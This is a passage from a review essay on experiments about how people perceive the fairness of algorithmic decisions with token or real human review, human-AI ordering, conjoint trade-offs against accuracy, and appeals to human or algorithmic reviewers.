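| Low involvement | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 5.01 |
| Machine alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.83 |

### Real and token review

High reviewer involvement scored 0.36 points above low involvement, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). Each participant read about only one procedure, so none could compare the two levels of involvement directly.

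Decisions also scored well when the official did little. The machine alone scored 0.25 points below the human alone, and low involvement recovered 0.20 of those points. High involvement scored 0.56 points above the machine alone, which put it 0.31 points above the human alone. An agency could therefore hand most of its officials' judgement to an algorithm, say so openly, and score about as well as if the officials had done all the work.

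Hermstrüwer and Langenbach take this as a sign that people accept some delegation. They also point out that high involvement gives up much of the efficiency expected from algorithms, because the official still analyses every case. The procedure people like best is therefore the most expensive, while low involvement offers savings and appears to reduce perceived fairness only a little.

The 80% is less certain than it looks because it is a ratio of two small differences. In their 2022 discussion paper, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach concluded that people perceived low involvement and the human alone "as equally fair". In the published version, they claim only that people did not perceive the two as differently fair. This is safer because the observed difference is 0.05 points (p = 0.168), and with about 400 people per group, the true difference could easily be a tenth of a point larger.

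The cause of the 0.20-point gain is also unclear, because the official in the low-involvement version differs from the one in the machine version in two ways. He sometimes analyses a case, and he can always override the algorithm. The power to override could account for anywhere from none to all of the gain.

Low involvement is also a mild form of token review. "Sometimes" could mean one case in three, and participants may have imagined that the official picks out the doubtful cases, which would be a sensible way to divide the work. An official who approves four hundred refusals in a morning without changing any might be rated no fairer than the machine, or even less fair if people resent the pretence of review.

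Other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. The sample was 63% male and unusually well educated, and all four procedures scored above the midpoint of the scale, whereas Kern and colleagues' German respondents mostly chose the lower half of theirs. Participants were also observers rather than people subject to the decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked them how far they would want the procedure used in their own case and for the general public, and the two sets of preferences did not seem to differ, but participants were only imagining their own case.

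### What people think of the human

Adding a reviewer to an algorithm raised scores by similar amounts in all three settings. Low reviewer involvement raised scores above those for the algorithm alone by 0.24 points in the police setting, 0.16 in the school setting and 0.23 in the refugee setting. High involvement raised them by 0.52, 0.59 and 0.58. The same people rated all three settings, so the results are not independent. In the police and refugee settings, the gain from low involvement was not statistically significant by itself.

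Ratings of the human alone varied much more across settings. Participants rated the unaided police officer about as fair as the machine (4.51 against 4.50), which left almost no gap for a reviewer to close. Low involvement closed 79% of the gap between machine and human in the refugee setting but only 36% in the school setting, where participants rated the board's own decision significantly fairer than one made with low involvement (p = 0.004). Without the police setting, the overall share of the gap closed falls from 80% to about 53%.

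Token review therefore seemed as fair as human decision-making partly because people had a low opinion of the police. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that trust in the police had fallen after repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. They also note that a board made the school decision, while a single official made each of the other two. An agency that wants to predict how fair people will find token review should first find out what the public thinks of its staff.

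The interviews in some vignettes may also have narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions. In the school and refugee settings, an official interviews the applicant or refugee under every procedure, even when the machine decides alone. If people value a human reviewer mainly because they want to be heard or treated with respect, the interview may already have met some of that need. The gap could be larger when a bank refuses a loan by email without an interview.

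### The role of expected accuracy

People might see a procedure as fairer when the reviewer does more simply because two assessments seem more accurate than one. Participants expected the best estimates from high involvement, rating it 5.20 out of seven, compared with 4.90 for the human alone. In a mediation analysis by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, expected accuracy accounted for a considerable part of the fairness advantage of high involvement over the human alone. None of the procedures had two officials assess the same case separately, so a second human opinion might have improved perceived fairness as much as an algorithm did.

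Expected accuracy does not explain why the machine alone scored lowest on fairness. Participants expected it to be about as accurate as the human (4.83 against 4.90, p = 0.223), yet considered it less fair. The difference in fairness barely changed when the researchers controlled for expected accuracy. The similar accuracy expectations fit poorly with the reductionism account, which implies that participants should also have expected the machine to make worse estimates.

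However, low involvement's good fairness rating may partly reflect the accuracy participants expected from the algorithm. On average, they expected slightly more accuracy from low involvement than from the human alone (5.01 against 4.90). When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach held expected accuracy constant, low involvement scored lower on fairness than the human alone, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.067). High involvement still scored higher than the human alone, also with marginal significance (p = 0.063), and clearly higher than low involvement (p < 0.001).

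Perhaps people do find the procedure less fair when the official does nothing, but their trust in the algorithm offsets this. If so, the idle reviewer would lose support once people learned that the algorithm made mistakes, which is when a reviewer is most needed. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The result misses the usual threshold for significance, and participants rated accuracy immediately after fairness, so their overall impression could have affected both ratings.

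### Why small experiments miss a token reviewer

Most experiments in this field are too small to detect a gain of 0.20 points. The number of participants needed depends on how large the gain is compared with the ordinary spread of ratings. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume a standard deviation of 1.55 points, which makes the gain from low involvement about 0.13 standard deviations. In a simple comparison of two groups in which each person gives one rating, the number of people needed in each group is

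*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). For *d* = 0.13, the formula gives roughly 930 people per group. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives very different numbers:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard deviations | People needed per group |
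|---|---|---|---|
| High involvement and machine alone | 0.56 | 0.36 | 120 |
| High and low involvement | 0.36 | 0.23 | 300 |
| Human alone and machine alone | 0.25 | 0.16 | 610 |
| Low involvement and machine alone | 0.20 | 0.13 | 930 |
| Human alone and low involvement | 0.05 | 0.03 | 17,000 |

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach had only about 400 people per group. They calculated that with groups of this size they could reliably detect differences of 0.27 points or more, even at a lenient 10% significance level. They present this as support for their results, but two of the differences they report, 0.20 and 0.25, are smaller than 0.27. They could detect these smaller differences because everyone gave three ratings, which makes each person's average more precise.

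The simplest test treats each participant's three ratings as if they came from three different people, which overstates the certainty (p = 0.031 for low involvement against the machine). A regression that allows for repeated ratings, and adjusts for the setting and participants' backgrounds, gives a similar result (p = 0.017). So the gain from low involvement is probably real, but I would want to see it repeated before relying on its size.

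These numbers help explain why the 2023 loan experiment detected no effect of human oversight. With about 133 participants in each group, it had less than a one in five chance of detecting a gain of 0.13 standard deviations at the 5% level. Its reviewer also resembled the low-involvement official, since he decided only when the AI had low confidence. Occasional review may therefore help a little, even though the loan experiment did not detect it.

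The Bayes factor in that experiment favoured no effect, but this does not rule out a small one. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis predicts, and an effect of 0.13 standard deviations looks much like no effect in a sample of 267. However, the loan experiment would have had a better than 80% chance of detecting a gain from its reviewer as large as the gain from high involvement. These percentages are approximate because the loan experiment averaged seven questions, and such averages usually vary less than answers to a single question.

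The Mechanical Turk experiment on work qualifications is harder to reconcile with these results. Its data are consistent with an effect the size of low involvement's, but not with the 0.56 points from high involvement, even though the staff it described considered every case. Perhaps participants imagined staff glancing at each result, whereas the high-involvement official analyses the material afresh.

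More realistic experiments tend to be smaller still. *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) studied how the stakes of a decision and the division of work between humans and AI affect citizens' perceptions. Its 43 participants used a self-service kiosk for public services. A person secretly operated the kiosk, which appeared to work by itself (the Wizard-of-Oz method). Participants probably learn more about a procedure by going through it than by reading a paragraph about it, but a sample of 43 is far too small to detect an effect like that of low involvement.

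### Whether the human goes first or last

Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2023) kept the amount of human work the same but changed when it happened. In *Who should be first?*, 134 American employees read about a company that hires people after two rounds of interviews. In one version, AI interviewers decided who passed the first round and the company's division managers then decided who got an offer. In the other, the managers went first and the AI made the final choice. Participants rated procedural fairness on a five-point scale, using questions adapted from Newman and colleagues.

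Participants rated the process fairer when the AI went first (3.28) than when the managers did (2.80). Jiang and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on promotions with 183 employees in China and found almost the same difference (3.55 against 3.06). These differences are 0.50 and 0.60 standard deviations, larger than any in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, though the samples are much smaller.

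Participants' preference for having the AI go first is surprising if people want a human to look at their case, because applicants the AI rejects never meet a manager, whereas every applicant does when managers go first. The preference suggests that participants cared more about who had the final word than about how many people got human attention. They may also not have thought about the applicants rejected in the first round, since the text did not say what happened to anybody. An applicant whom the AI had just rejected might well disagree with them.

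Jiang and colleagues explain the preference by "ability-power fit", the match between what the AI can do and how much power it has. The second round carries more power because it settles who gets the job, and people doubt that an AI is capable enough to decide that. In the promotion experiment, the researchers also varied the AI's ability. Some participants read that it could recognise candidates' abilities and personal qualities and rarely missed relevant information. Others read that it considered only a few aspects and might miss things.

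When the AI was less able, putting it last lowered fairness ratings by an estimated 0.64 points through poorer fit. When it was more able, the estimated drop was 0.13 points, and the data were consistent with no effect. This suggests that people may care less about a human having the final word if they think the AI performs well.

The measure of fit is a weakness in this explanation. One of its questions is whether there is a good match between the AI's abilities "and the power it has been granted in this interview process". Agreeing comes close to saying that the process is appropriate, and in the hiring experiment the answers correlated at 0.85 with perceived fairness. This problem affects the explanation but not the difference between the two orders, which does not depend on the measure. The descriptions of the AI also had a fairly weak effect. Participants rated the able AI's abilities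 at 3.33 out of five and the less able one's at 2.99.

Ling, Shao and Cai (2026), in *Who Leads the Dance?*, report the same preference in three further online experiments, on financial investment, consumer recommendations and promotions at work. People saw both the procedure and the result as fairer, and were more satisfied with the process, when the AI went first. The advantage was larger when the outcome was unfavourable. It was also larger when people thought the AI was less capable, in line with the promotion experiment in China.

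The finding about outcomes matters because people who get what they wanted rarely question the procedure. It seems to conflict with the Mechanical Turk experiment, where staff involvement may have made failure feel worse. Both findings can be true, because Ling and colleagues compared two processes that each involved a human, whereas the Mechanical Turk experiment compared a process that involved staff with one that didn't.

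For the same reason, the experiments on order cannot show how much a human adds. Jiang and colleagues did not test a process with only managers or only AI. Having a manager decide last may make the process seem fairer than full automation, or having an AI overrule a manager may seem especially unfair. A bank or employer considering adding a final human round to an automated process would need to know which is true.

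### What decision subjects don't know

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants knew from the vignette whether the review was real or token. People facing actual decisions usually do not know. They may read in a letter that an officer reviewed the decision, but they are unlikely to read that he usually follows the algorithm without checking. The experiment therefore shows how people judge a reviewer's effort once they know about it, but provides little evidence about whether they could detect token review themselves.

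It also lacks the version closest to such a letter, one that mentions a reviewer without saying how much he does. If people assume that a reviewer checks every case, an agency whose reviewer does little could get the high-involvement score of 5.20 instead of the 4.84 it would get by describing his role honestly. If they assume that officials mostly sign what the computer produces, an agency whose reviewer does a lot would get a lower score by not saying so. The large gain in the Amsterdam rentals experiment gives some support to the first possibility, although that vignette said that the civil servant used his or her own judgement.

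The description of low involvement was also candid, so participants who read it had no reason to feel deceived. The 0.36-point difference between high and low involvement may therefore understate what an agency would lose if the public learned that its review was token.

"Always" and "sometimes" are also vaguer than the details a journalist or a court might uncover, such as how many minutes the reviewer spends on each case, how many cases they review per day or what share of recommendations they reject. Neither Hermstrüwer and Langenbach nor Jiang and colleagues gave participants any of these figures.

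Even with such figures, people might find it hard to judge a reviewer. A loan officer who rejects 2% of an algorithm's recommendations may be signing almost everything unread, or he may be checking every file carefully and finding that the algorithm is nearly always right. Participants told only the 2% figure would again have to guess. To find out whether they recognise token review, researchers would also need to vary the algorithm's error rate, so that some participants read about an officer who misses most of the algorithm's mistakes and others about an officer whose algorithm makes few.

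## Choice experiments that weigh human involvement against accuracy and other safeguards

If people want a reviewer mainly to catch mistakes, they should value the reviewer more when the algorithm makes more mistakes. Few of the experiments so far can test this, because most did not tell participants how often the algorithm was wrong. In a conjoint experiment, researchers state the error rate and vary it independently of the human's role and other safeguards. Participants choose repeatedly between two options with randomly drawn features. Market researchers have used the method since the 1970s to find out which product features matter to buyers.

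### How a conjoint experiment works

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems each. For every pair, they asked: "Which system would you prefer to be evaluated by?" A table on the screen described each system by six features:

- **Who decides.** The AI decides alone, the AI screens applicants first and a human then decides, or the AI makes suggestions and a human decides.
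- **Error rate.** The system wrongly rejects about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.
- **Explanation.** Applicants do or don't get a meaningful explanation of the decision.
- **Opt-out.** Applicants can or can't ask for a human evaluation from the start.
- **Appeal.** A human will or won't look again after a rejection.
- **Bias audit.** The system does or doesn't have an independent audit for bias.

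These features allow 144 different systems. In one pair, System A let the AI decide, wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. System B was the same except that a human decided using the AI's suggestions, it wrongly rejected 30%, and it gave an explanation. If a job seeker picks B, that choice doesn't show whether the human or the explanation was the reason. But over some 15,000 choices, systems with and without a human decider had much the same mix of error rates, explanations and appeals, so if people chose the ones with a human more often, the human was the reason.

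Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, proposed the usual way to measure this, the average marginal component effect. It is the mean change in the probability that people choose an option when one level of a feature replaces a reference level, averaged over the other features. In principle, the calculation for a human decider has three steps:

1. Take one system and one rival. Find the probability that people choose the system if a human decides on the AI's suggestions, and the probability if the AI decides alone and everything else stays the same. Subtract the second from the first.
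2. Do the same for every other combination of features that the system and its rival could have.
3. Average the differences, giving more weight to combinations that occur more often.

As a formula, with *c* standing for one combination of the system's other features and all the rival's features, the effect is

Σ [Pr(chosen, human decides, *c*) − Pr(chosen, AI alone, *c*)] × Pr(*c*)

Nobody can observe all these probabilities, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the effect by comparing how often job seekers chose each kind of system. They chose 60.4% of the systems in which the AI made suggestions and a human decided, and 32.0% of those in which the AI decided alone. The difference is 28.4 percentage points, or 28.7 in a regression that also accounts for the other features.

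The shortcut works only if people's choices don't depend on the pairs they saw earlier or on which system appears on the left. Adjusting for both made almost no difference to the job seekers' results. The effect also depends on the range of options the researchers include. If every system had wrongly rejected between 1% and 2% of qualified applicants, accuracy would probably have mattered much less.

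The 0.287 figure understates how often people preferred a system with a human to an AI-alone one. About a third of the AI-alone systems were paired with another AI-alone system, so people had to choose an AI-alone system in those pairs. Excluding these pairs, the published averages imply that people chose the system with a human over an AI-alone one about 77% of the time.

### Twenty fewer wrongful rejections per hundred

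Human involvement had a larger effect than any of the other safeguards, and about the same effect as a large cut in errors.

| Change to the hiring system | Change in probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 0.257 |
| Appeal to a human | 0.156 |
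| Opt-out to a human | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

About three quarters of the AI-alone systems offered an appeal, an opt-out or both, and each of these leads to a human. So the effect of a human decider is largely the effect of getting a human by default when one might be available on request anyway. The effects of the appeal and the opt-out add up to 0.285, the same as the effect of a human decider, but adding them assumes that having one does not make the other less valuable.

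Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt expected job seekers to value an appeal and an opt-out more when a human was already involved. They found no difference for the opt-out and a gain of 0.025 for the appeal, but the gain was not significant in an alternative statistical model. Job seekers also showed no sign of treating an appeal as a substitute for a human decider, which would have led them to value it more when the AI decided alone.

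Two systems show about the same gain over an AI that decides alone and wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. In the first, the AI still decides alone but wrongly rejects only 10%, a gain of 0.285. In the second, the error rate stays at 30% but a human decides based on the AI's suggestions, a gain of 0.287. The gains are nearly equal, but the second system wrongly rejects 200 more of every 1,000 qualified applicants.

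Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt warn against reading such comparisons as an exchange rate. The effects are averages over people who may want different things, and they combine how many people prefer a human with how strongly they prefer one. Suppose that 40% of job seekers always choose the human, while the other 60% lean slightly towards the AI and choose it 55% of the time. The human would be chosen 67% of the time, even though most job seekers lean towards the AI. This probably did not happen here, since about three quarters of respondents chose systems with a human more often than systems without one. But some respondents may have refused an AI-only system at any error rate, while others paid little attention to who decided.

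### The value of a human as errors rise

The experiment was designed mainly to find out whether people value safeguards only for correcting mistakes or also for showing respect. An appeal provides the clearest test. If people want it only to reverse wrongful rejections, they should value it far more when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejects 10%, because three times as many qualified applicants will need it.

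A non-significant difference would not show that the effect was negligible, so the researchers used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they set the limit for a negligible change at 0.05 in the probability of choice. They then ran two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of 0.05 or more and the other to rule out a fall of that size. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

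The change in the appeal's value was well within the limit of 0.05. The appeal was worth 0.150 at the lowest error rate, and its value changed by only 0.001 between the lowest and the highest (90% interval −0.020 to 0.022). The opt-out and the bias audit also met the limit, but the audit's result is less convincing because its interval extends to a rise of 0.032, about half of the audit's value at the lowest error rate. A fixed limit of 0.05 allows a larger proportional change when the effect is small.

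Human involvement did not pass. The table shows its effect at each error rate and the approximate shares of systems chosen, calculated from the published averages.

| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | Chosen, AI alone | Chosen, human involved | Effect of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 74% | 0.285 |
| 20% | 31% | 60% | 0.289 |
| 30% | 20% | 44% | 0.239 |

Including a human increased the share of people who chose the system slightly less at the highest error rate. We would expect the opposite if people valued the human simply for correcting errors. The drop may arise because people rarely choose a system that makes many mistakes, with or without a human, which leaves less room for a difference in shares. This affects odds less, where odds are the chance of being chosen divided by the chance of not being chosen. Based on the shares in the table, a human multiplied the odds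 by about 3.4 at the lowest error rate, 3.3 at the middle one and 3.1 at the highest. The researchers also analyzed the odds and found no significant change (p = 0.21). The human's effect therefore stayed roughly level, and may have fallen a little, but did not grow as errors increased.

This is weaker evidence against error correction than it seems, because the error rate described the whole system. If a system with a human decider wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, those are the errors left after the human has made any corrections. Job seekers who read the table this way had no reason to expect the human to correct more errors when the error rate was higher. They also had no reason to prefer the human at an equal error rate, unless the human offered something besides accuracy. The preference itself is therefore better evidence that people want more than error correction, provided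 they believed the numbers.

An appeal comes after the rejection, so this problem affects it less. But respondents learned only that an appeal was available, not how often appeals succeed. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt point out that people may lose faith in the appeal as errors increase, or may take it as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate suggests. Either reaction could hide a real interest in correcting mistakes.

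### Applicants whom no person sees

The two arrangements with a human differ in which applications the human can see, and this matters for token review. If the AI only makes suggestions, the human can look at every application, but if it screens applicants first, no human sees the ones it rejects.

Job seekers preferred the first arrangement by only 0.030, so the screening version kept about nine tenths of the advantage over an AI that decides alone. The margin barely changed as wrongful rejections became more common, shifting by 0.005 across the range of error rates (95% interval −0.026 to 0.036). The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the results suggest that there was no large increase, which one would expect if people wanted a human to reverse the AI's wrongful rejections.

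Perhaps job seekers care more about who makes the final hiring decision than about the earlier stages. That would fit the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, whose participants preferred a process in which AI went first and managers chose last. Alternatively, the job seekers may not have noticed the difference between the two arrangements. Both descriptions ended with "human decides", and neither spelled out that some applicants would never reach the human. A respondent comparing twelve entries in a table could easily focus on those two words. Comparing how much job seekers value an appeal under each arrangement could separate these explanations. Those who noticed the difference should want an appeal more when the AI screens, because it would guarantee that a human looks at a rejected application.

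Under either explanation, an employer could get most of the credit for having a human decide, although applicants rejected at the first stage gain nothing from the human's involvement. The "AI suggests" arrangement may not be much better in practice, since it also covers a manager who accepts every suggestion.

### Smaller effects among observers and permit applicants

Other choice experiments have found a much weaker preference for humans. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) surveyed 9,030 American adults. Each respondent compared ten pairs of decision-makers that either released or jailed defendants before trial, or granted or refused bank loans. A table showed the rate of crimes or loan defaults that resulted from each decision-maker's choices, and the percentage of low-risk people it wrongly jailed or refused loans,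 separately for white and minority groups.

About a third of respondents were given only choices between a human and an algorithm. The performance figures for both were randomly drawn in the same way, so neither was better on average. These respondents chose the human about 54% of the time in the pretrial case and 52% for loans, or 7.6 and 4.3 percentage points more often than the algorithm, compared with the 77% implied by the job seekers' choices. In the pretrial case, an algorithm could offset its disadvantage with a crime rate 8 percentage points lower, on a scale from 10% to 50%.

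The averages combine groups with opposing preferences. In the pretrial case, about 40% of respondents believed that human judges are both fairer and better at keeping crime low in the real world, and they chose the human 63% of the time. About 33% believed the same of algorithms and chose the algorithm 56% of the time. This suggests that people did not rely only on the figures they were shown. If job seekers similarly suspected that an AI would do worse than its stated error rate, part of their preference for a human would reflect concern about accuracy. But Bansak and Paulson asked the pretrial respondents about their beliefs after the ten choices, so respondents may have adjusted their beliefs to match those choices.

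Equal treatment of racial groups mattered little in respondents' choices. In the pretrial case, they valued removing a 20-point gap in wrongful jailing between the groups about as much as lowering the rate by 3 points for both. No reduction in the gap could have made up for the preference for human judges. Yet when asked directly, 26% ranked equal error rates as their top priority, compared with 20% who chose low error rates. People seem more willing to endorse group fairness than to give up other things for it, which may also be why the bias audit came last among the job seekers' safeguards.

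Bansak and Paulson did not include decisions made by a judge and an algorithm together, so their results show what people think of replacing a judge, but not what they think a judge adds to an algorithm. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) varied the human share of a combined decision. In December 2019, they asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between systems for processing work visas and residents' parking permits. An administrator handled the application in every system, and the algorithm made 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision.

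For visas, raising the human share from zero to 75% increased the probability that respondents chose a system by 0.04. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% increased it by 0.18, and removing the right to appeal lowered it by 0.09. The human share mattered even less for parking permits. When officials had wide discretion to judge applicants' needs, respondents seemed to favour a human share of 25% over none, but not a larger one, though this result was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Horvath and colleagues also asked people to rate each system's fairness. In that analysis, the largest human share added just 0.02 for visas, again significant only at the 10% level, and had no detectable effect for parking permits.

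The wording probably explains much of this. The version with the least human involvement said that an administrator processed the application while the algorithm made the whole decision, which nearly describes token review rather than an AI deciding alone. Respondents may have given that administrator some credit, so a larger human role had less to add. A percentage of a decision is also hard to picture. An official who makes 25% of a decision might decide a quarter of the cases, or give the algorithm's score three times the weight of his own opinion.

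In one respect this experiment tests error correction better than the hiring experiment does, because the accuracy figure referred to the algorithm rather than the whole system. An official would have many errors to correct at 80% accuracy but very few at 99%. Horvath and colleagues had expected human involvement to make up for poor accuracy and other drawbacks, but found little evidence that it did. For visas, the value of a 75% human share was about 0.02 lower at 99% accuracy than at 80%, with a standard error also of about 0.02. Because the overall human effect was only 0.04, the data are compatible both with people no longer wanting the official once the algorithm is nearly perfect and with accuracy making no difference to whether they want one.

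Personal stakes may explain some of the remaining contrast. The job seekers imagined an employer judging them, and about three quarters said that an AI had evaluated them before. Bansak and Paulson's respondents were judging how courts and banks should treat other people, and few British residents need a visa to work in Britain. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) found in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* that claimants and other people want different things from AI in benefit decisions, so observers' preferences may be a poor guide to those of the people affected. But people affected by a decision do not always prefer a human. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), an American law review article, reports that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about themselves in a range of scenarios, especially when the algorithm had practical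 advantages.

### Forced choices and ratings

The job seekers' strong preference for a human seems to conflict with the loan experiment, in which human oversight left fairness ratings unchanged. The results differ partly because choices and ratings measure different things. Someone who finds a human decider only slightly better will still choose the human every time if the systems are otherwise equal. A high share of choices therefore shows that people agree or are consistent, but not that they feel strongly. On a seven-point scale, the same slight preference might move the average by only a tenth of a point, too little for the loan experiment to detect.

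A paired choice shows respondents the two arrangements side by side, which most vignette experiments do not. It also measures which arrangement they prefer rather than how fair they think each one is. A job seeker may prefer a human evaluator because she hopes to charm him, and still think the AI's procedure is fair.

The format cannot fully explain these results, though. The job seekers also rated how acceptable each system was, and their ratings ranked the features in nearly the same order as their choices did. Horvath and colleagues forced people to choose and still found a small effect. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) had 1,213 American adults judge government proposals one at a time. Human involvement still made the proposals more acceptable, as did explanations, notice and the chance of a hearing. Accuracy mattered most when people judged how efficient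 a proposal was.

The human's role seems to matter at least as much. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt suggest that their result differs from that of the loan experiment partly because their descriptions named the person who decides, while the bank's employee mainly supervised. The human made the decision in both arrangements that job seekers liked, and also in the German and Amsterdam experiments in which combined decisions scored well.

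The way accuracy is described can also change the ranking. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) notes that Ploug and co-workers (2021) found human involvement and explanations more important than accuracy in medical diagnosis, but described accuracy only in phrases such as "somewhat better" than a physician. Such phrases may have made accuracy seem less important than a percentage would. No conjoint experiment can therefore establish that people care more about human involvement than about accuracy in general, because each can only compare one description of a human with one difference in accuracy.

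Another weakness of hypothetical choices is that people don't experience the drawbacks of the safeguards they choose. The job seekers could choose an appeal without waiting weeks for the result, and a human evaluator without getting a slower reply. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points to repeated findings that people in surveys overstate what they would pay for things, but also to a 2015 study by Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto in which survey answers about immigrants agreed with real-world decisions. That agreement suggests that surveys can show which features people favour, but it is weaker evidence that they can show how much inconvenience people would accept to get them.

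Job applicants also rarely get to choose the system that judges them. They can only decide whether to apply, and the experiment did not let participants reject both systems. On separate five-point scales, the job seekers averaged 2.85 on whether employers have the right to use AI in hiring decisions and 3.24 on their intention to apply to employers that do. An employer that removed the human from hiring decisions might therefore lose approval without losing many applicants.

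## Experiments on human and algorithmic reviewers of contested decisions

Wang and colleagues found that job seekers wanted to be able to appeal to a human, but every appeal in their hiring experiment went to a human, so the results cannot show whether a second algorithm would have done as well. A few other experiments start with an algorithm's decision and vary who reviews it. Participants tend to say they prefer a human reviewer, but it is much less certain whether they then find the decision fairer.

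### A second look at a refused loan

In the experiment about Kim's loan, participants did not rate an appeal to a person as clearly fairer than an appeal to the same AI system. This is odd if they took the description literally, because the same system should refuse Kim again when given the same file. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) raise this worry in *Designing for Contestation*, asking whether an algorithmic review would "simply result in the same decision". Participants may have assumed that Kim could send in new information, or they may have given the bank credit for offering an appeal without thinking about what it could achieve. The experiment was also small enough that it could have missed a slight advantage for human review.

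Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues studied the review itself in *What's the Appeal?* (2022), also with a loan scenario. They varied who the reviewer was, how the review worked and how long it took, and had people choose between the processes. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part in the review and a quick answer. Later authors summarise the experiment as showing that the type and speed of the review mattered more than who the reviewer was. These findings are compatible, because a person may prefer a human reviewer but still accept an algorithmic one for a faster answer. The ranking of these factors also depends on the range of delays offered.

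In a survey that accompanied the choices, people thought the fairest process was a human review in which they could participate. They cited dignity and human involvement, but also the likelihood of a favourable result and the chance to have their situation fully understood. Part of the apparent preference for a human may therefore be a preference for being heard, as Thibaut and Walker would have expected.

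### Hoping to change the reviewer's mind

In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) argued that people prefer human review because humans seem easier to influence than algorithms, and people who contest a decision want control over the process to improve their chance of winning. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued interacting with the reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and ensure understanding.

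The study supports the theory only in part. Researchers cannot randomly assign a desire for control, and people who want a lot of it may differ from others in other ways, such as how much they trust computers. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of public submissions, suggests that distrust of algorithms may underlie calls for human review. The finding about interaction also fits two theories, because someone who wants the reviewer to understand her may want a better result or the recognition that Lind and Tyler's group-value model describes.

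Research on first decisions gives the control account some support. Schaap, a researcher interviewed in AIhub's *benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023), described experiments that presented humans and computer systems in the same way and varied how much people benefited from the decision and how much control they had. People preferred whichever gave them the most benefit or control. Schaap thinks earlier studies exaggerated the preference for humans by comparing, for example, an empathetic doctor with a robot good at calculations. The same objection could apply to a study of appeals in which the human listens to the applicant and the algorithm only recalculates a score.

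If people want a human reviewer because a human is easier to sway, their preference is hard to reconcile with some of Leventhal's rules of fair procedure, such as consistency. A reviewer who gives way to a persuasive applicant is less consistent, because the next applicant may argue less well. The person appealing might still call the process fair because it gives her a chance, while an observer who compares the two applicants might not. An experiment that asks participants only about their own appeals would not reveal this difference.

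Human review can also produce a worse result than the person hoped for. *Second Opinions* examined loans on LendingClub, an American lending platform that randomly selected some borrowers for verification, which allowed a human to review the algorithm's decision. Borrowers who were verified paid significantly higher interest rates than unverified borrowers with identical observable credit profiles. The reviewers' adjustments also helped predict defaults beyond the AI's predictions, so the reviewers had apparently noticed real risks that the algorithm missed. These borrowers had not asked for a review, and somebody who has already been refused has less to lose from one. But the result shows that a competent reviewer aims for accuracy, which may or may not help the person under review.

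Language models complicate the comparison because they can respond to objections. An applicant can't argue with an algorithm that only recalculates her score, but a language model can respond to her objection and prompt her for a missing payslip. If people want a human reviewer mainly so they can influence the decision, they should mind an algorithmic reviewer less once they can argue with it, though this should help much less if they want recognition from another person. To separate these motives, an experiment would have to give a human and a language model the same powers and the same stated rate of successful appeals, and let people put their case to either.

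### Suspended accounts and deleted posts

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on appeals against social media account suspensions. They compared different forms of appeal with no appeal, and measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the algorithmic decision and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these perceptions.

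Users' appeals suggest a reason. Users objected to the suspension itself, but also to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who can restore an account can address only the first of these complaints. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Lance Brown Eyes, who had a good idea why Facebook had suspended his account, because the company had a "real name" policy at the time. A sympathetic reviewer could have accepted that this was his name, but probably could not have withdrawn the policy.

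Users who contest moderation decisions almost always ask for a human reviewer, and they would rather deal with the moderators directly. So people can strongly want a human reviewer even if being offered an appeal doesn't make the company's decision seem fairer to them. They may doubt that the reviewer will do anything, or want their account back and care little about the procedure.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, compared different kinds of human with an algorithm. They showed American Facebook users real-looking moderation decisions and varied at random who had supposedly made them:

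- **Paid contractors**, whom the company trains on its rules.
- **An algorithm**, which detects banned content automatically.
- **An expert panel**, with specialists in fields such as law, human rights and journalism.
- **A digital jury** of ordinary users, who deliberate together.

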